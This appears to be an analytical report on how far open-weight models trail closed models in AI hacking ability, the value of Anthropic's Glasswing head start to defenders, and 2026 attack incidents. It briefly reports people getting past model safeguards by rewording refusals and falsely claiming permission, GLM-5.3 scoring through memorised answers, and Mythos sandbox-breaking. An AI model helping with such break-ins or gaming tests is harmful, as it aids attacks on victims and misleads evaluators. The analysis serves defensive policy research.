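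### Why the other figures differ

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI about hacking ability. CAISI combined several tests using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. It estimated that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

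Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed models by more in hacking than in general ability. It estimated the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking, Barry found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, by Lyptus Research, measured the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of a human expert's time, and found that the older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

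| Measured by | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests combined | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
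| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests combined | 6–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Several | Security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |

Oddly, GLM-5.3 has a longer lag than GLM-5.2, although it is the better model. It came out in August, so its lag of six to seven months puts it level with models from January or February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were released. But in July, AISI (on its short tasks) and CAISI had already rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Either GLM-5.3 barely improved on GLM-5.2, which the other tests contradict, or Epoch AI's index rates Z.ai's models lower than those tests do.

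The index is probably harder on Z.ai's models because most of its tests involve building exploits, where those models are weakest. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. The gap was much smaller on CAISI's other main hacking test, where the two models scored 39.3% and 48.4%. That test uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

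Published tests can also overstate a model's ability, because its training data may include the answers or its developer may have trained it on similar problems. CAISI's software tests show how much this might matter. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.2 also scored well below Opus 4.6 on the private test, so its lag there was longer than the four months it showed on hacking.

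CAISI's two main hacking tests are public, so its four-month figure could be too low for the same reason. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs examined by the security company Irregular, which tested the model. Memorised code doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has published. But closed models were trained on the same public code, and memorisation distorts the measured lag only if it helps one side more than the other.

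Open-weight models trail closed models in hacking by roughly four to eight months, according to the table. The low end comes from public tests of short tasks, and the high end from long attacks and exploit-building. A reasonable planning figure is about four months for amateurs finding simple flaws and about seven for complete attacks on companies.

### Converting months into ability

How much a lag of several months matters depends on how fast closed models are improving. AISI has estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the longest tasks a model can complete when it is *L* months behind are shorter by a factor of 2^(*L* ÷ 4.7). This factor is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for a lag of seven. If the best closed model can complete a ten-hour task, an open-weight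 model four to seven months behind can complete a task of about 3.5 to 5.5 hours.

Lyptus Research estimates longer doubling times of 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019 and 5.7 months for models released since 2024. Using 5.7 months, the factors are 1.6 and 2.3. GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months, or one doubling, so it could handle tasks about half as long as those the closed models of its day could handle. Lyptus Research estimated that GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of success on tasks a little over three hours long.

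Results on "The Last Ones" provide a rough check. In July 2026 the best closed American models completed 28.5 of its 32 steps on average, Moonshot's newer open model Kimi K3 completed 17, and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The closed models therefore completed 1.7 times as many steps as Kimi K3 and 2.6 times as many as GLM-5.2, which is near the calculated range. However, the steps aren't equally long, and the closed models nearly finished the course, so they might have gone further on a longer one.

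Models can also manage longer tasks when given more computing. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex a budget of ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the model's task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. An attacker who spends more on an open model might therefore make up for its whole lag, at least on tasks where persistence helps, though someone with access to a closed model can spend more as well.

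The April models cast doubt on the doubling time. Ho (2026) reviewed about 15 hacking benchmarks in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, a seven-month lead means Mythos Preview can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the trend predicted.

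One jump could be a one-off, after which progress returns to the old pace from a higher level. If the pace itself has increased, open models could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability widens. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every three months, a lag of four to seven months would mean open models are limited to tasks 2.5 to 5 times shorter. It is hard to tell which is happening, because testers can no longer say how long a task a model could manage once it completes most of the hardest ones. Only eight of AISI's 70 short tasks are at the top level, and Smith's *Claude Mythos Scores 73% on Expert CTF, Completes Full 32-Step Network Attack* reports a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level puzzles.

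### When rivals matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good case for checking the lags because it has a definite announcement date, 7 April 2026, and several organisations tested it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models. According to Smith, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

The first rival to Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out 16 days later, on 23 April, and matched it in some skills but not in building exploits. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full network attacks. It scored 70.5% on CAISI's puzzles against Mythos Preview's 65.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. On ExploitBench it scored 40.7% against Mythos Preview's 57.2%.

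By July OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* ranks it ahead of even Mythos 5 on the simulated network, based on AISI's charts. Anthropic's exclusive period lasted about two weeks by one measure and at most about three months by another. Both periods are too short for OpenAI to have started its work in response to Mythos Preview, and Axios had already reported in April that OpenAI was finishing something similar.

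### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 was the first open model to reach one of Mythos Preview's milestones, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced. Moonshot released it on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, which is statistically hard to distinguish from Mythos Preview's three in ten.

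Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploits. It captured 32% of the milestones in ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models of July reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. They had also become more reliable on the network, where the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

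Reliability matters less to an attacker who can try again. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only two. But AISI's simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. At a real company, defenders would probably notice the failed break-ins well before the 22nd attempt, so reliability matters more there than in the simulation.

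Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later, on 14 August. According to Axios, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the testing. After the two weeks, anyone could download the model under a permissive licence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploits.

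The extra two weeks only lengthen GLM-5.3's lag behind Mythos Preview from 4.2 months to 4.7. They could give defenders a short warning, but people who have the weights can soon get past the controls Z.ai was strengthening. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

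Whether GLM-5.3 had really caught up depends on the skill. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

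By the usual method, Z.ai was about two months behind Anthropic at finding flaws, though NSFOCUS's results show that CyberGym scores depend heavily on the harness and are nearing the test's maximum. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was well behind at building exploits, and more time didn't help it catch up. With four extra hours, GLM-5.3 finished 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 finished 66 more. Because companies have good reason to choose tests that flatter their own products, the results in which Z.ai's model lost are more convincing than the one in which it narrowly won.

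GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though the test setups may have differed. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 was 21.4% in one July publication and 24% in another publication two weeks later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance.

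ExploitBench uses published flaws, so Irregular's finding about memorised code applies to it. On Anthropic's private exploit test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Four successes are few, but memorisation alone doesn't easily explain them, and they put GLM-5.3 ahead of Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic had publicly released in early February, on this test.

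Open models also trail closed ones on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of them, often completing the early stages before going wrong. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI also showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox, which is further evidence that its skill isn't confined to benchmarks.

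Fasano and colleagues concluded on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The evidence supports this for building V8 exploits, where open-weight models caught up in less than five months. Epoch AI's wider index doesn't support it, because GLM-5.3 scored at about the level of February's closed models. Anthropic has an incentive to present open models as dangerous, because it sells a closed one with safeguards. It also has an incentive not to tell customers that a cheap rival matches its own model, although this was weaker by September because it had already replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5.

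### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic had forecast that abilities like Mythos Preview's would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, which is October 2026 to April 2027 counting from the April announcement. By Anthropic's own judgement of GLM-5.3, the forecast was too slow by at least a month. By Epoch AI's index, it could still turn out right, because as of early December, eight months after the announcement, no published result had put an open model at Mythos Preview's level across the whole range of tests.

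The forecast probably went wrong because it treated hacking as a single ability. An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's network milestone in under four months, though less reliably, and its V8 exploit-building in under five. As of October, no open-weight model had matched its hacking ability broadly. A forecast based on AISI's earlier lag of four to seven months would have put the match between August and November, which would have been rather more accurate, even though AISI had warned against using the lag to make forecasts.

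Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, might partly explain how quickly open-weight models catch up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes researchers at Graphistry who suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment. If the researchers were right, closed developers could lengthen the lag by guarding their models' answers better, but nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.2's or GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from distillation.

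### Tests since October

Open models came closer still in two tests from November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison by the Israeli company A Security, which built new web applications with planted flaws so that no model could have seen them in training. Among the open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GLM-5.3 on average, and the other closed models, from OpenAI and xAI, found fewer.

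A private test in which open models won is a useful but small counterexample to the idea that they do well only on published material. Each application had 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12, and only one flaw separated first place from third. A Security's own system also gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, so the test, like AISLE's in April, left out much of the work of deciding where to look. The comparison included no Anthropic models.

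The testing company Vals tested models, including a restricted one, on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak reached about 81% of the goals and a DeepSeek model 73%. On the harder network, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's reached 21. If Vals weighted the two networks equally, DeepSeek's model did slightly better than OpenAI's on the easier one. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

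The Vals result fits the earlier pattern, in which open models nearly match closed ones on short attacks but fall behind as attacks involve longer chains of steps. The result may understate the lag, because OpenAI announced a stronger security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November and gave it only to selected customers.

Anthropic's models also improved. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, from November, found 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws in Anthropic's own test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. One security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found in Firefox, in code that earlier Claude models had searched all year.

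No published test compares an open model with Mythos 5.2. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model should match it between March and June 2027, probably in finding flaws before building exploits. GLM-5.3's record suggests that March is realistic for a single benchmark and June for complete attacks, unless closed models made another jump in November like April's.

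## What the lead is worth to defenders

A closed model's lead of four to eight months helps defenders only if they use that time to find flaws and get fixes onto people's machines before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected software makers. Judging that plan requires an estimate of how long such a lead lasts, and the record of secret exploits gives only limited help with that.

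### What carries over from exploits

AI developers can lose exclusive access to a capability in some of the same ways that attackers lose exclusive access to an exploit. Competitors can develop similar capabilities independently, since they train on the same public code and published research and test on many of the same benchmarks. When one developer announces a new ability, the others learn that it is possible. Using an exploit or a model can also let others copy it, since a target can capture the exploit and a competitor can distil the model by training on its outputs.

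One patch ended Alder's exploit, but the holder of a model like Mythos Preview could have asked it for another way in. Patches remove the easiest flaws, which only makes it harder for such a model to find others. A leaked exploit also loses value as people update their machines, but released model weights don't lose value this way, and nobody can recall them.

BUSBY's mean lifetime of 6.9 years is therefore a poor guide to how long a model's lead will last. At the matching rate of 0.145 a year, the chance of losing exclusivity within six months would be about 7%, and even the higher rate for new exploits gives only 11%. OpenAI had a partial rival to Mythos Preview after 16 days, and an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's Chrome exploits in under five months. The 6.9 years is the average time before an outsider finds one particular mistake and makes it public, and nobody is looking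 for many of these mistakes. A rival AI developer can reach the same skill by any route, and several well-funded companies are trying to.

The history of secret methods is a closer match, because a method, like a model, yields many attacks. GCHQ's and IBM's methods stayed private for two to 16 years, but the field had few outside researchers then. A skill that a whole industry is pursuing could plausibly stay private for only months. The evidence on clustering also applies, since many searchers now work with similar tools. So do the measurements of patching, because fixes reach users the same way whether or not a model found the flaw.

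The measured lag of open-weight models is the best available figure for defenders to plan around, but a theft could end the lead sooner, and an AI developer might be as slow to notice the theft as Trenchant was.

Defenders using a model can also find and patch flaws that others are keeping secret. If Mythos Preview finds a flaw that Alder has been exploiting, the patch ends Alder's access without Anthropic ever learning of it. Spy agencies may have lost many exploits to the project, but only they could know how many.

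### Who got Mythos Preview first

Anthropic announced its plan, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among those with access. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got the model. Anthropic promised $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations.

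In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

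These companies own the code they searched, so they could fix a flaw without first persuading anyone that it was real. Fixing flaws in open-source software was harder. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

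By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of these projects, who had fixed 75. The Indian Express gives an average of about two weeks per patch. That average can cover only the fixed flaws, so it leaves out the 455 still open, some of which would take far longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

### 217 fixes or 629

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings. Most entries show only a digital fingerprint, which hides the finding but lets readers confirm later that Anthropic had it. The security firm VulnCheck used the ledger to audit the project, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 of the 37,966 findings were marked "fixed" on 2 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that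 Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers.

At least 400 of the 4,866 already had a patch. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day shows 629 patched flaws, and only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the dashboard's includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

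The table collects the published snapshots. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), a mailing-list archive that quotes the dashboard. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), who does VulnCheck's counting.

| | Reported to maintainers | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | – |
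| Early September | about 2,300 (ledger) | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck emphasized that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard gained 208 over the same period, so the ledger's small increase mostly reflects how Anthropic updates it.

VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,650 in those two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows that Claude had reported the same bugs more than once. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic sat on them, and took the rise as confirmation, but the count doesn't measure what outsiders found.

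Garrity's September count contains some evidence of rediscovery. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, equal to about 9% of the 202 flaws then marked fixed. Other researchers had presumably found some of the 18, and programmers may have removed others by accident, as happened with 21 of BUSBY's exploits.

Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, which may well be the larger benefit. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products below its criticism. Infosecurity Magazine also mistakenly describes the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276 valid unique findings, when they are 92% of those and 13% of all 37,966.

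Even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Much of the delay came before maintainers received a report. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. They confirmed 6,009, or 94%, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates. Others were real flaws that neither Anthropic nor the firms had had time to report, so finding them had not yet helped defenders.

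Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check and warns that some may be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, had received 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine still awaited a decision. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

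Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because so many were arriving from all sources. A flaw that its reporter rates low or medium is therefore public from the day it is reported. The policy gives up secrecy for minor flaws so that maintainers have more time for serious ones, which seems reasonable as long as reporters' ratings are roughly right.

KIberblick runs its own small bug-hunting service and checks every finding by hand before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is tiny and the company is describing its own product, but the result fits Anthropic's explanation of where the bottleneck is.

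### How much exposure a lead removes

A rough calculation shows how the length of the lead and the speed of fixing work together. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders report every flaw on day 0. Each flaw waits for a fix, with a median of 90 days, and then each machine waits for somebody to install it, with a median of another 43 days, the figure in Verizon's 2026 report. If both waits end at constant rates, the daily rates are *a* = ln 2 ÷ 90, or 0.0077, and *b* = ln 2 ÷ 43, or 0.0161. A machine is still exposed to a flaw after *t* days if the two waits together last longer than *t*:

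share still exposed = (*b* × e^(−*a* × *t*) − *a* × e^(−*b* × *t*)) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

After four months, 63% of the exposure is left. Flaws without a fix account for 40 percentage points of that, and flaws whose fixes haven't been installed account for the other 23. After seven months, 35% is left.

Open-source maintainers have been much slower than this. Between 22 May and 2 November they patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, while the number of open reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If that number rose steadily, an open flaw had about a 0.11% chance of being fixed on any given day, which means a median wait of 21 months. If most of the new reports arrived after early September, as the ledger suggests, the median is closer to 15 months. The table uses 18 months.

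| Length of the lead | Still exposed, median fix 90 days | Still exposed, median fix 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 63% | 92% |
| 5 months | 52% | 89% |
| 6 months | 43% | 86% |
| 7 months | 35% | 83% |

The slow column is probably too pessimistic, because maintainers will never patch incorrect reports and have no reason to hurry over trivial ones. Exposure falls much faster for software that updates itself. If a browser maker fixes flaws in a median of 14 days and users install the fix in a median of seven, only about 0.5% of the exposure remains after four months.

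One more month of lead reduces exposure by about 11 percentage points when the median fix takes 90 days, and by three when it takes 18 months. Halving the 90-day median would leave 44% exposed after four months, about as good as two extra months of lead. For a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports, funding maintainers would probably help more than any measure that keeps models closed for longer.

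The blogger jyn argued in September that finding and fixing flaws had become the easy part and that the hard part was deploying the fixes, for example in power grids that still run Windows Server 2012. That fits software whose makers fix flaws promptly, but not the slow column, where after six months 79 of the 86 points come from flaws with no fix.

Assuming that everyone reports on day 0 overstates what the lead is worth to defenders. According to the ledger, Anthropic had reported about 2,300 flaws by early September and about 5,080 by November. The dates are approximate because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, but more than half of these reports seem to have reached maintainers after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

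The calculation also treats every open flaw as a danger, but most aren't. An open-weight model won't find them all again, and attackers won't exploit most of those it does find. If it found half of 5,000 flaws and attackers exploited the usual 1.4% of those, about 35 would lead to attacks. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. At the usual rate, attackers would have exploited about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20. Most of these flaws are recent, though, so attackers have had little time to use them. Even one exploited flaw can cause widespread harm if, like the one EternalBlue used, it lets an attack spread from machine to machine.

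The exposed machines also don't all face the same risk. In the first case, 23 of the 63 points at four months come from machines whose owners haven't installed an available patch, and attackers can study that patch to work out how to attack them.

### Attacks since GLM-5.3's release

Attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3 since the end of August 2026. Kumari reports that even its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours when given public information about them. One was a recently disclosed Chrome flaw. The work took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. By jyn's estimate, a machine that can run this version costs between $5,000 and $15,000.

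Some attacks came quickly both before and after open models could reliably build exploits. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported in September that attackers were using a flaw that let anyone read files on a GitLab server, where companies keep their source code. Attackers had exploited Copy Fail just as quickly in April, before any open model could reliably build such exploits.

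Five serious security incidents then became public between 16 and 23 October, and people online began to speak of a "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a security firm's review, sorts out which of them led to real attacks:

| Incident | What attackers are known to have done |
|---|---|
| PHP2Shell (PHP) | Took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls; many other attempts |
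| Brotli decoder (Node.js and other software) | CISA reports exploitation; one recorded attack failed in all 50 laboratory replays |
| Plex media servers | Installed cryptocurrency miners and proxy software |
| GitLab | Nothing reported for the new flaw; attempts on one fixed on 12 October |
| eMudhra certificate keys | No confirmed misuse |

The firewalls were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, the Linux flaw that the fix for Dirty Frag had accidentally opened. Dream Research, which found the campaign, saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

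Defenders of Plex servers had plenty of time. Plex released a fix in early August, a description of the flaws appeared on 16 October, and attacks began a day later. People run these servers at home and often don't update them until something breaks. A longer lead for closed models would not have helped them.

Hacktron also tested whether models could adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to a new server, which requires matching that server's memory layout. The best closed models did this within hours, while none of the open models Hacktron tried succeeded. If that result is typical, the gap between closed and open models was still protecting a large number of web servers two months after GLM-5.3's release. But Hacktron expects the gap to narrow, and a better harness might close part of it.

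Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, for a break-in at the software company ConnectWise. The group reportedly used ARTEX, an openly available AI attack framework, against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, at about 2,900 login attempts a minute. This is weak evidence, because AI agents wrote the summary and nobody read it before publication. The attack may also have relied on a closed model, since an open framework can run on one.

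The strongest case is still exploit_agent, which ran partly on models that no AI company could cut off and broke into organisations. Google learned of it only because its operator was careless. Victims can rarely tell which model helped to write an attack, so investigators are likely to identify careless users of open models and miss careful ones. A lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is therefore only mild evidence that few people are attacking with it.

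Open models have also helped defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach caused by OpenAI.

### Whether the head start mattered

AISI describes the lag as a short preparation time for defenders. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to get ready for faster and more sophisticated attacks. The autumn's events mostly support them. PHP had a patch for PHP2Shell before most attackers knew there was anything to look for, which is roughly how a lead should work. But the Plex owners and the maintainers with a year's worth of unread reports had the same time to prepare and got little from it, so a warning that time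 is short helps only people who can act on it.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the window had effectively closed by June. He argues that straightforward hacking no longer needs the best models, and his main example is a young man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The researchers who recovered the hacker's files found that he gave vague instructions and let the models work out the rest. He told the models he had permission to test the targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got round each refusal by rewording the request. Uren concludes that governments should stop trying to restrict models and prepare for everyone to have one as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

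The example shows that safeguards on closed models are weak, but the hacker didn't use an open model. Uren's claim that he could have done the same with the open model Qwen 3.6 is plausible but untested. Uren also concedes that Kimi 2.5, the open model he discusses, was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, which is the capability Anthropic was trying to hold back. In June no open model could build exploits like Mythos Preview's. One could by the end of August, though Hacktron's test suggests that the open models it tried still fell short on a harder exploit in October. Restricting Mythos was therefore moot for routine break-ins by June, as Uren says, but it gave defenders about five months' lead on advanced exploits.

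In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe agrees with Uren, but for a different reason. He argues that no single task, such as writing an exploit, is usually what holds criminals back. A private model that helps a little with every stage of an attack may be worth more to them than a much more capable one that somebody else controls. The operator of exploit_agent relied on known flaws and did not need a model like Mythos.

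Restrictions can also have drawbacks. The South China Morning Post reported in *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) that the US order in June created an opening for Chinese developers.

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more break-ins, but that they would have looked like a faster version of what was already happening. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and, more than a month after its release, little had visibly changed.

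This argument has three weaknesses. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for Chrome's V8, but did not match it on Epoch AI's wider index of hacking ability. A month is also a short time compared with how long the secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found had gone unnoticed. Most importantly, GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of patching. An attacker with Mythos in April would have faced a Firefox that still contained the 271 flaws Mozilla was about to fix, and the partners' other products also had flaws that were not yet fixed. The restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary may partly explain why September was quiet.

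On 30 October, after the wave of critical flaws, Lambert (2026) revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the victim visits the attacker's page.

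The events of October gave Lambert a weaker reason to change his mind than it seems. Researchers working with an OpenAI project found the PHP flaws, and Le Fil IA reports another researcher's claim that Claude, a closed model, broke eMudhra's keys in a single request. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that a rise in recorded flaws doesn't mean successful attacks have risen at the same rate. The October events show that AI can find critical flaws faster than people can patch them, but they show much less about what criminals do with open weights. The exploit_agent case, which Google published two and a half weeks after Lambert's second article, is more direct evidence on that question.

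The podcast host Rob Wiblin has also shifted his view of Mythos. In April he said it would be an actual disaster in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated its abilities.

Epoch AI examined that question in June, and Ho found a large improvement in building exploits, but an improvement in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That rise isn't proof, because those months also brought up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. On curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Ho thought its practical advantages lay more in raising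 fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered. The later curl reports and Claude's inflated severity ratings are evidence against even those advantages, though they cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

If Ho is right, the restriction protected people mainly against new exploits, while the money and attention that came with Glasswing produced many of the patches. Anthropic could have paid for much of the search for vulnerabilities months earlier, using an older model, and attackers with enough money could have done the same.

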